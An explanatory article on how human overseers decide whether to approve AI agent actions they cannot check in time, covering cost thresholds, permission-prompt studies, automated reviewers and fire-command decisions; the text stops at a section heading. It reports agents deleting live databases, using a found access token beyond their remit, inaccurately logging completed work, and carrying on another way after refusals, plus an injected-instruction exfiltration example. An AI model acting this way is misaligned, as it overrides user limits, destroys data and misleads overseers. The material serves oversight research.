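# How overseers should decide when they cannot verify AI outputs before acting

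## The decision an overseer faces when checking takes too long

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The overseer is the person responsible for allowing or stopping these actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied almost a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models and found that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Verifying an action means establishing by an independent check that it is safe. Overseers often have to decide before anyone can do that. Fire commanders, pilots and triage staff have faced the same problem for much longer.

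An agent that manages an online shop's database might ask permission at 1:50 a.m. to delete all order records more than seven years old, because a large import starts at 2:00 and needs the space. The command looks right, but the date column it filters on might hold the date of each customer's first order. In that case, the deletion would also remove last week's orders from customers who first ordered more than seven years ago. The overseer on call could check by restoring a backup to a spare machine and running the deletion there, but that would take forty minutes.

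The overseer can approve the deletion and let it run, block it, hold it until it can be checked, or escalate the decision to someone else, here perhaps the engineer who designed the table. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats escalation as an ordinary route for an overseer who sees a risk they cannot deal with. It also points out that nobody can intervene without the authority, the skill and the means to do so. An overseer who can watch an agent but has no button to stop it lacks the means.

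If the overseer doesn't decide in time, the system applies a default chosen, knowingly or not, by whoever set it up. A sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) denies actions by default and allows only those that meet its listed conditions. Other systems approve by default, though nobody quite intended it. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, quoted in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), said there was no confirmation request first.

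### Three different times

In the shop's case, the check takes forty minutes, the overseer has ten, and the harm becomes irreversible within seconds of approval. These three problems need different remedies, though people tend to group them together as "time pressure".

Industrial engineers distinguish these two times. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines the term as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A companion entry, EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, covers the time between an alarm and the deadline for acting on it. The overseer's ten minutes correspond to operator response time, and the seconds before the records are gone correspond roughly to process safety time. An important difference is that the overseer's ten minutes run before the action, and the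 seconds before the harm start only when the action does.

An overseer can approve first, verify afterwards and undo the action if the check fails, as long as they can finish both the check and the repair before any harm becomes irreversible. They can delay the decision until the check is done if that will happen by the deadline, or if they can postpone the deadline without unacceptable consequences. If neither option is available, they must approve or block based on what they already know, or find someone who knows more.

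A request for approval can also come too late to matter. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a checkpoint placed after a payment, a sent message or a changed record can only document consent. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which controls a reader could identify. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, checkpoint placement in six, and means of recovery in two. Developers may have controls they do not describe, so these counts measure disclosure. Still, an overseer who relies on such documents will often learn what an agent did but not when anyone could have stopped it.

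Some checks are fast enough to remove the problem. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) estimates that a check written in code takes microseconds and one by a language model acting as judge takes seconds. But code can answer only narrow questions. In the paper's example, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates, but if it also has to decide what counts as "material", it will clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all. In the shop's case, code can almost instantly count the rows that the command would delete, but finding out whether the shop still needs them takes longer.

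### False approvals and false blocks

A false approval lets a harmful action through, and a false block stops a harmless one. How often each error happens depends on both the reviewer and the requests. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, and the catch rate is the share of those harmful actions that the reviewer stops.

Suppose that 10,000 requests like the shop's arrive and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests and passes 95% of the harmless ones will stop 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, and will wrongly approve 10 harmful ones. This reviewer is good by most standards, yet more than five in six of the stopped requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

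A low base rate also causes approval fatigue, which means that people scrutinize actions less when they have to approve many that are mostly harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since a perfectly careful overseer would also approve most harmless commands. Stronger evidence comes from the company's own experiment, in which human reviewers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

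A separate weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which people accepted an AI recommendation when checking it would have taken more effort than relying on it. An agent that explains itself well can make the bias worse.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, describes such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He was moving a website with Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. When he saw Terraform creating a long list of resources that should already have existed, he asked why and cancelled the command. Later, while cleaning up the duplicates, the agent proposed running Terraform's destroy command because it would be the cleanest way to remove what Terraform had created.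 "That looked logical", he writes, and he let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an old file listing his real infrastructure. The command deleted a live course platform, two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

The agent's argument was fine in what it covered, but the fault was in a file it didn't mention, so rereading the argument would not have revealed it. Verifying therefore requires an independent check. On the first occasion, Grigorev saw a sign that something was wrong and acted on it correctly.

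### What each choice costs

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes how a doctor can decide whether to treat a patient, test first, or do neither. The choice depends on the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor withholds treatment if that probability is below a lower threshold and treats without testing if it is above a higher one. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds. An overseer faces the same decision, with a harmful action in place of the disease and blocking in place of treatment.

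Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the loss if a harmful action runs, and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. Approving then costs pH on average, and blocking costs (1 − p)B. Approving is cheaper when pH is less than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters here. If a harmful deletion would cost a thousand times as much as a needless refusal, the overseer should approve only when the chance of harm is below about one in a thousand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, illustrate the point with a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without asking. Before it ships something valuable it should confirm the address, although the address is exactly as doubtful in both cases. (They charge the cost of refusing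 on every refusal, including refusals of harmful actions, so their threshold is B/H. When H is large the two formulas give almost the same number.)

Holding has a price of its own. Call it D: the cost of the delay and of the check. On top of that come the errors that the check still makes. If s is its catch rate and c the share of harmless actions that it passes, a hold costs

D + p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)(1 − c)B

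The middle term is the harm that the check misses, and the last term is the value lost when the check wrongly stops harmless actions.

Suppose that p is 1% for the shop's request, that losing live orders would cost 100,000, and that refusing a harmless deletion would cost 100 because someone would have to rerun the import the next day. Suppose also, for now, that the import can wait, that the delay and the check together would cost 20, and that the check passes 95% of harmless deletions. The right-hand column of the table shows the same request with the harm reduced to 1,000.

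| Choice | Average cost, H = 100,000 | Average cost, H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,000 | 10 |
| Block | 99 | 99 |
| Hold, catch rate 90% | about 125 | about 26 |
| Hold, catch rate 99% | about 35 | about 25 |

With the larger harm, approving is by far the worst choice, even though the deletion is 99% likely to be fine. The 1% risk is ten times the threshold of about 0.1%. Holding is best if the check catches 99% of harmful deletions, but refusing outright is better if it catches only 90%.

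A check that catches nine in ten harmful deletions gives some information, but not enough to change the decision. After the deletion passes such a check, the probability of harm is still about 0.106%, just above the threshold of 0.0999%. The overseer should therefore block the deletion whatever the check finds, so running it gains nothing. In the shop's case, the check would have to catch about 92.6% of harmful deletions before holding was better than blocking. Wang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect check, there is a size of harm beyond which even a favourable result cannot justify going ahead, and the overseer should decline without checking.

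The same calculations give Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. With the 99% check, holding is the cheapest choice when the risk is between roughly 0.025% and 6.8%. With the 90% check, the range narrows to 0.028% to 0.74%, and the shop's 1% risk is above it.

Wang and colleagues also built a gate that uses this method to decide which of an agent's assumptions to check before the agent acts. On simulated tool-use tasks, the gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and its measured rate of harmful approvals stayed at zero. However, it let only 44% of proposed actions proceed.

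In the shop's case, the import must run within ten minutes and the check takes forty, so the overseer cannot hold the request until the check is done. Approving has an expected loss of 1,000 and blocking has an expected loss of 99, so the overseer should block, even though the import will fail needlessly 99 times in 100. Before blocking, the overseer should try escalating, because the engineer who designed the table may know in two minutes what the column contains. The formula for holding also applies to escalating, with the other person's numbers in place of the overseer's. If nobody answers, the expected loss per request is 99 when the default is to block and 1,000 when the default is to approve.

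The catch rate can sometimes be changed too. Many checks produce a score, and someone decides how high it must be to raise the alarm. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* argues that doctors who treat a test's accuracy as given will test too little, because the best cut-off shifts with the probability of disease. Suppose a stricter setting raises the catch rate of the shop's check from 90% to 99% but lets only 80% of harmless deletions pass. Holding then costs about 50, half as much as blocking, even with four times as many false blocks as before. People triaging casualties deliberately accept false alarms for much the same reason.

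### Making the harm smaller

The right-hand column of the table describes a reversible action, meaning one whose effects cost little to undo compared with the harm it could do. If the shop keeps deleted records for two days and restoring them costs 1,000, approving is the best option, at an average cost of 10. Checking first is worse because the delay alone costs twice as much.

Railway, a hosting company, made this change after an accident that appears to be the PocketOS deletion, described from Railway's side. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent found an access token on a customer's machine and used it to send a deletion command to Railway's programming interface, which ran the command at once. A person deleting the same data through the web dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay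 to both routes.

Delays like this have drawbacks. In a support thread, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user could not relaunch a service because the deleted data still counted against the storage limit, and the user had no way to shorten the wait. In the shop's case, keeping the old records for two days would defeat the purpose of the deletion unless the shop had somewhere else to put them. Approving a reversible deletion is still better than running the 99% check on an irreversible one, as long as the extra storage costs less than 25 per request.

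Someone also has to notice the mistake in time, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose one harmful deletion in twenty goes unnoticed until the records cannot be recovered. The average harm then rises from 1,000 to 5,950, and the expected loss from approving rises to about 60, more than the expected loss from using the 99% check.

An action is not reversible just because the damage was later undone, if the overseer could not have counted on that beforehand. Neither overseer could in these two cases. PocketOS got its data back two days after the deletion, and Grigorev recovered his after 24 hours, when engineers at his cloud provider found a copy that he could not see.

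### The numbers an overseer rarely has

An overseer usually has a fair idea of B and D, the losses from a needless refusal and from a delay. The share of harmless actions that a check passes is also easy to measure, since harmless actions are plentiful and people complain when the check blocks one. The other three quantities are harder to estimate.

The probability of harm is hard to know even as an average. It can't be estimated from approval figures, because a fatigued reviewer approves harmful actions along with the rest. For a single request, it depends on details like the meaning of one column. When H is large, the overseer would need to tell a risk of one in 500 from a risk of one in 2,000, which nobody can do by looking at a command. Reversibility helps here as well, because it lowers H. With H at 1,000, the threshold rises to about 9%, and a person might be able to sense whether a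 request is that suspicious.

Catch rates come from tests that use planted harmful actions. Claude Code has an automated reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. After outside researchers attacked the reviewer, Anthropic put its miss rate at 7% and warned readers not to assume the same rate on real traffic. The attacks were synthetic and designed to find weak spots, so the true rate could be lower, but it could also be higher for kinds of accident that the tests didn't include.

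The size of the harm, H, may be the worst of the three to estimate, because an overseer can be confident and wrong about it. Grigorev believed he was deleting duplicates, and if he had been right, H would have been close to zero.

Evidence from medicine suggests that intuition is a poor substitute for the formula. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when clinicians should treat suspected tuberculosis that no test has confirmed. The calculated threshold was a probability of about 2% to 3%, but clinicians said they would want 20% to 50%. Their estimates of the separate risks were close to those in the literature, and the gap appeared only when they combined the risks into a threshold. Regret seems to explain part of the gap, since the clinicians gave more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than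 to one caused by untreated disease. In one study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. It is unclear whether overseers lean the same way, because a doctor who treats is plainly taking action, whereas an overseer approves or blocks with the same single click.

Designers of agent systems tend to work without the missing numbers by sorting actions according to features that anyone can see. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage, then blocks some, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate stops safe actions if its categories are too coarse, but very fine categories take a lot of work to keep up to date. The sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sends every order, payment and deletion to review,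 whatever its value, because none of them can be undone. Under that rule, a person would have to review both the shop's request and the deletion of a single test record.

Few actions might need a person. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible. But a model made that estimate by judging each action separately, so it doesn't account for reversible steps that could together have an irreversible effect.

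## Developers approving a coding agent's commands

Software engineering makes up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled for its study of autonomy, so developers have had more practice than most people at approving and blocking what agents do. They usually do this through a permission prompt. A coding agent works on its own until it reaches an action that its settings don't let it take without approval, then shows the developer the action and waits for a yes or no.

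*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical set of rules, from a system that helps scientists run computing jobs. The agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It has to ask before it submits a job. It also has to ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions.

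Often the developer sees only the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code shows the raw text by default, while some other products ask "Allow this action?" and give no context at all. Raw text tells an expert what the agent will run, but not always what will happen when it does. An example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weak review by users played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt told them too little to judge by. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

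### One dangerous command in each session

The catch rate of 13.6% quoted earlier comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

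The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the reviewer, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The person would have caught one extra command for about every 175 dangerous ones. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, someone would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one that the reviewer missed.

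The testers did especially badly on the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, stopping six when their usual rate would have stopped about 16. Perhaps commands that look harmless to a model also tend to look harmless to people. Adding a person to an automated reviewer helps most when the two fail on different cases, and here they mostly failed on the same ones. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if they worked with an automated reviewer. They might become even less careful, or they might check more closely if they saw only a few doubtful commands.

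An approval from such a person is weak evidence that an action is safe. The shop's deletion has a 1% chance of being harmful. If the person on call stops 13.6% of harmful requests and approves 97% of harmless ones, their approval lowers that chance only to about 0.9%, which is still roughly nine times the threshold for approving.

The testers' catch rate was also lower later in a session, at about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, and they may have been careless from the start.

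Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. If all the testers had kept stopping commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and some 870 would still have gone through. The testers may have already had a habit of clicking yes, failed to see what the command would do, or not cared much about a computer that wasn't theirs.

The last possibility is a serious limit on the experiment. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful, or less careful if they assumed that nothing in it could do real harm. Anthropic does not report how often they blocked harmless commands, which makes the catch rate hard to judge, because a person who refused every command would catch 100% of the harmful ones. The company was also testing its own product while deciding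 whether to make the automated reviewer the default.

Software developer Simon Willison discussed the results on his blog in August 2026. He readily believed that constant approval requests fail, but pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

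### Studies that counted both kinds of error

Two smaller studies measured false blocks as well as false approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or denied each action separately.

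| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Good requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, raw command | one per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, each action approved separately | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |

People stopped a far larger share of the bad requests when a third or a half of all requests were bad. This would be expected if people become careless when dangers are rare, but the studies also differed in participants, tasks and definitions, and none varied the base rate alone. Yan counted any action outside the user's request as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, they stopped about 68% of the overreaching actions. Anthropic's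 experiment is the closest of the three to ordinary work, at least in its base rate.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether better prompts help. People shown a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those shown the action's exact details approved 43%, and those also shown the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps approved 33%. A fourth version arranged the same facts to show what the action would lead to, and people who used it approved 24%. The drop from 33% to 24% could be chance, since each group had only 20 people.

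These gains came with slower decisions. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full log and 33 with the summary of consequences. For someone who answers a hundred prompts a day, moving from the short description to the summary would raise the time spent on them from about 27 minutes to 55. A team that wants people to read more detailed prompts will probably have to send fewer of them.

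Fewer prompts may not be enough, though. For another group in Yan's study, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. These people stopped 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% stopped by people who answered all 18 prompts. A day of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to set in, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a longer day.

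A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group stopped only about 40% of the overreach. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan compared whole designs, so it is unclear what caused the low rate. Still, the result suggests that letting people set rules in advance gives little protection if they mostly choose to be asked later.

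### Approving almost everything

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts comes from real work, so it fills part of the gap left by the experiment. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the rate at 93%. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so at 97% approval users can't be blocking much more than 3% of the harmless ones, which is lower than any false-block rate in the table.

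Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person, and doesn't measure how closely people watch the rest.

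Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these choices and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every few seconds cancels out the time the agent saves. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests again and again. In the survey, 34% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

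Some tools learn from a user's past decisions. A developer who has clicked yes forty times may have wanted all forty actions, or may have been tired or in a hurry. If the tool treats those clicks as a preference, it will learn to approve the kinds of commands the developer has stopped reading.

The resulting damage is harder to estimate. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

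These percentages cover only the sessions that safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, making the automatic mode slightly worse overall. This would happen whenever automatic sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also choose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work is. The comparison gives some support to the experiment, but it can't show that switching modes would halve the harm.

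Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its engineers had earlier written that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. That may be right, but none of these studies measured how much an experienced developer catches when reviewing a few serious changes to a system they know well, which is the kind of review Anthropic has in mind.

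### Approving plans and approving steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission requests. The difference is evidence that developers don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the developer wants, which they know better than anyone.

But rejecting a plan is often just part of writing it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers described planning with an agent as a negotiation, in which they would ask why it needed two classes or had laid out the folders in a certain way, and then ask for changes. Developers who send back a plan like this dislike its design, and their reasons may have nothing to do with danger. Anthropic also planted harmful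 commands but no harmful plans. The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show what share of harmful plans people would catch.

What developers look for may explain part of the difference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, named by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Just over half named a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and about as many said the agent had changed more than they asked. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A developer can often see a misunderstanding in a plan, and correcting it there takes little work because the agent has not yet acted.

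A good plan can still lead to a bad command. Alexey Grigorev would have been right to approve a plan to remove duplicate infrastructure. The damage came from one command that carried it out, using a file that no plan mentioned. Some products, including the coding agent Devin, replace approval of each step with approval of the plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. An overseer using such a product cannot refuse a bad command unless something else stops the agent before the command runs.

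Developers who approve each step separately can also miss problems created in earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

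Refusing one step may also achieve little, because the agent can pursue the same goal another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who refused several requests from an agent that was supposed to ask before acting. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Users often want an agent to look for another route, for example when it can finish the job without a password it was refused. But an overseer who objects to the goal has to reject the goal itself. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools offer separate ways to refuse an action and to rule out an approach.

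It makes sense to approve the plan for its overall direction and require separate approval for the few irreversible steps. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted something similar. When asked when an agent should check in, 65% chose changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

### What developers go by when they cannot check everything

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. The survey also found that 77% look harder when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Respondents are more likely to approve when the agent's access has clear limits, and 67% are less likely to approve when the action doesn't fit the task.

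These signs are sensible, and Grigorev's first, correct decision to cancel a command came from noticing something unexpected. But they work only if dangerous actions tend to look different from safe ones, and an overeager agent's mistakes often don't. In an example from Anthropic, a developer asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The developer expected to see a deletion, and this one fitted the task as worded.

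Many developers focus on checking the finished code, but a command can do harm that leaves no trace there. An agent might upload a password while it fixes a bug, and the fix would look the same. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who compare the old and new versions of files line by line did look more closely at several risky kinds of action, perhaps because the comparison gives them something concrete to check.

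Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to help much. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who rely heavily on agents may hear about more problems, so the gap doesn't show that warnings make people careless. The data are also self-reported, and some of the actions developers approve this way don't need close review. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a security briefing to fix the problem.

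Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use when they review an agent's finished work:

- They treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent did.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is right.
- They skim the output, or the agent's summary of it.
- They trust the agent when the subject is new to them.

Tests are the best of these shortcuts because they actually check the agent's work and run quickly. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and several developers in the study said the shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

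Trusting an agent is riskiest when the developer is working with unfamiliar technology. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". This is a clear case of automation bias, because he relied most on the agent when he was least able to check its work. Another developer gives the same task to two agents and feels safer when they agree. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct if the agents make different mistakes, but the example of Anthropic's testers and the automated reviewer shows how much two reviewers' failures can overlap.

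Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and most of the developers gave their agents small tasks. The interviews show that some developers take these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how often they lead developers to approve a mistake.

### The errors that a reasonable process hides

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, in which participants tried to find mistakes made by an agent that works in a web browser. The tasks were everyday ones such as looking up prices, so the results apply only partly to coding.

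In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two. Reading the log did not independently verify the agent's work, because the agent had written the log itself.

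The second study compared ways of summarizing a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time if they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time if they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the gap might exist because the tasks shown with the list were easier. The participants' explanations are better evidence, because people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable series of steps can include a guess, such as a guessed price, that a summary of the steps will usually leave out.

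Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and tested it against the ordinary one. People who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Their accuracy hardly changed, at 77% against 73%. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 on the ordinary display. The green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed, since a tick appeared whenever the agent's own record showed the requirement as met. If an overseer's confidence decides whether they look further, finding errors faster doesn't make up for being more confident in wrong answers.

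### From approving each step to interrupting

People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

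Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may give the agent longer and harder tasks, with more to correct in each turn. People who dislike working this way may also give up before they reach 750 sessions.

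It is also unclear how closely developers watch their agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely did so, and when they looked at the agent's log or reasoning, they mostly glanced at it. They noticed indirect signs of trouble instead, such as a task taking unusually long. Their tasks were small, which made it easier to wait for the result.

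The reasons for interrupting also suggest that people are mostly steering the agent. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The second was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other common reasons were that the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have stopped one.

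Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary saves the developer many approval prompts, and it works when a mistake takes a while to do harm. A developer who stops an agent after twenty minutes on the wrong approach loses only those twenty minutes. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a developer watching the screen would have had to read the command, understand it and stop the agent in that time.

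## Fire commanders who act on the first workable option

The officer in charge at a fire often has less than a minute to decide what the crews should do, and the fire may be behind a wall or under a floor. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe their 1985 interviews with 26 such officers. The officers averaged 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12.

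Each officer first described, without interruption, an incident that had been hard to command. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and looked for decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 of these in 32 incidents.

The commanders Klein and colleagues interviewed rarely compared options, and most didn't feel that they had made decisions at all. The researchers had expected them to compare just two options because they would be too rushed to weigh many. Interviewers sometimes had to ask what a novice might have mistakenly tried, to establish that an alternative had existed.

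At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. At 18 the commander compared options, and at 11 he had to invent one. About 122 of the decisions took less than a minute. (One table in the study prints 132, but its rows add up only with 122, which also matches the 78% given in the text.)

These times cover only the choice of action, not the time a commander spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues consider the most important part of many decisions. An overseer reading an unfamiliar command still has to do most of that work.

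### How a recognition-primed decision works

Klein and colleagues called this way of choosing a recognition-primed decision. It has five steps:

1. The commander recognises the type of situation from what they can see, hear and feel, what is probably causing it, and what they need to achieve.
2. Knowing the type, they also know roughly what should happen next.
3. One action comes to mind, usually the standard one for that type.
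4. If they have any doubt and enough time, they imagine carrying it out and look for problems.
5. They then act, adjust the action, or drop it and think of another.

A fire commander judges each option on its own and takes the first workable one. In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness. It fastens from the front, and when he imagined turning her over to attach it, he saw that this would endanger her and the crew. He rejected a strap for much the same reason, then tried to think of a simple way to use it differently and couldn't. His fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It could go on from behind and had only one buckle, so he told his crew to use it, less than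 a minute after he began considering options.

The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman, who was slender, slipped through it. She survived because a crew on a ladder below caught her. Afterwards the commander realised that a plain rope would have been better. He had found a workable option quickly, but he had imagined the wrong problems.

### The captain who ordered his crew out

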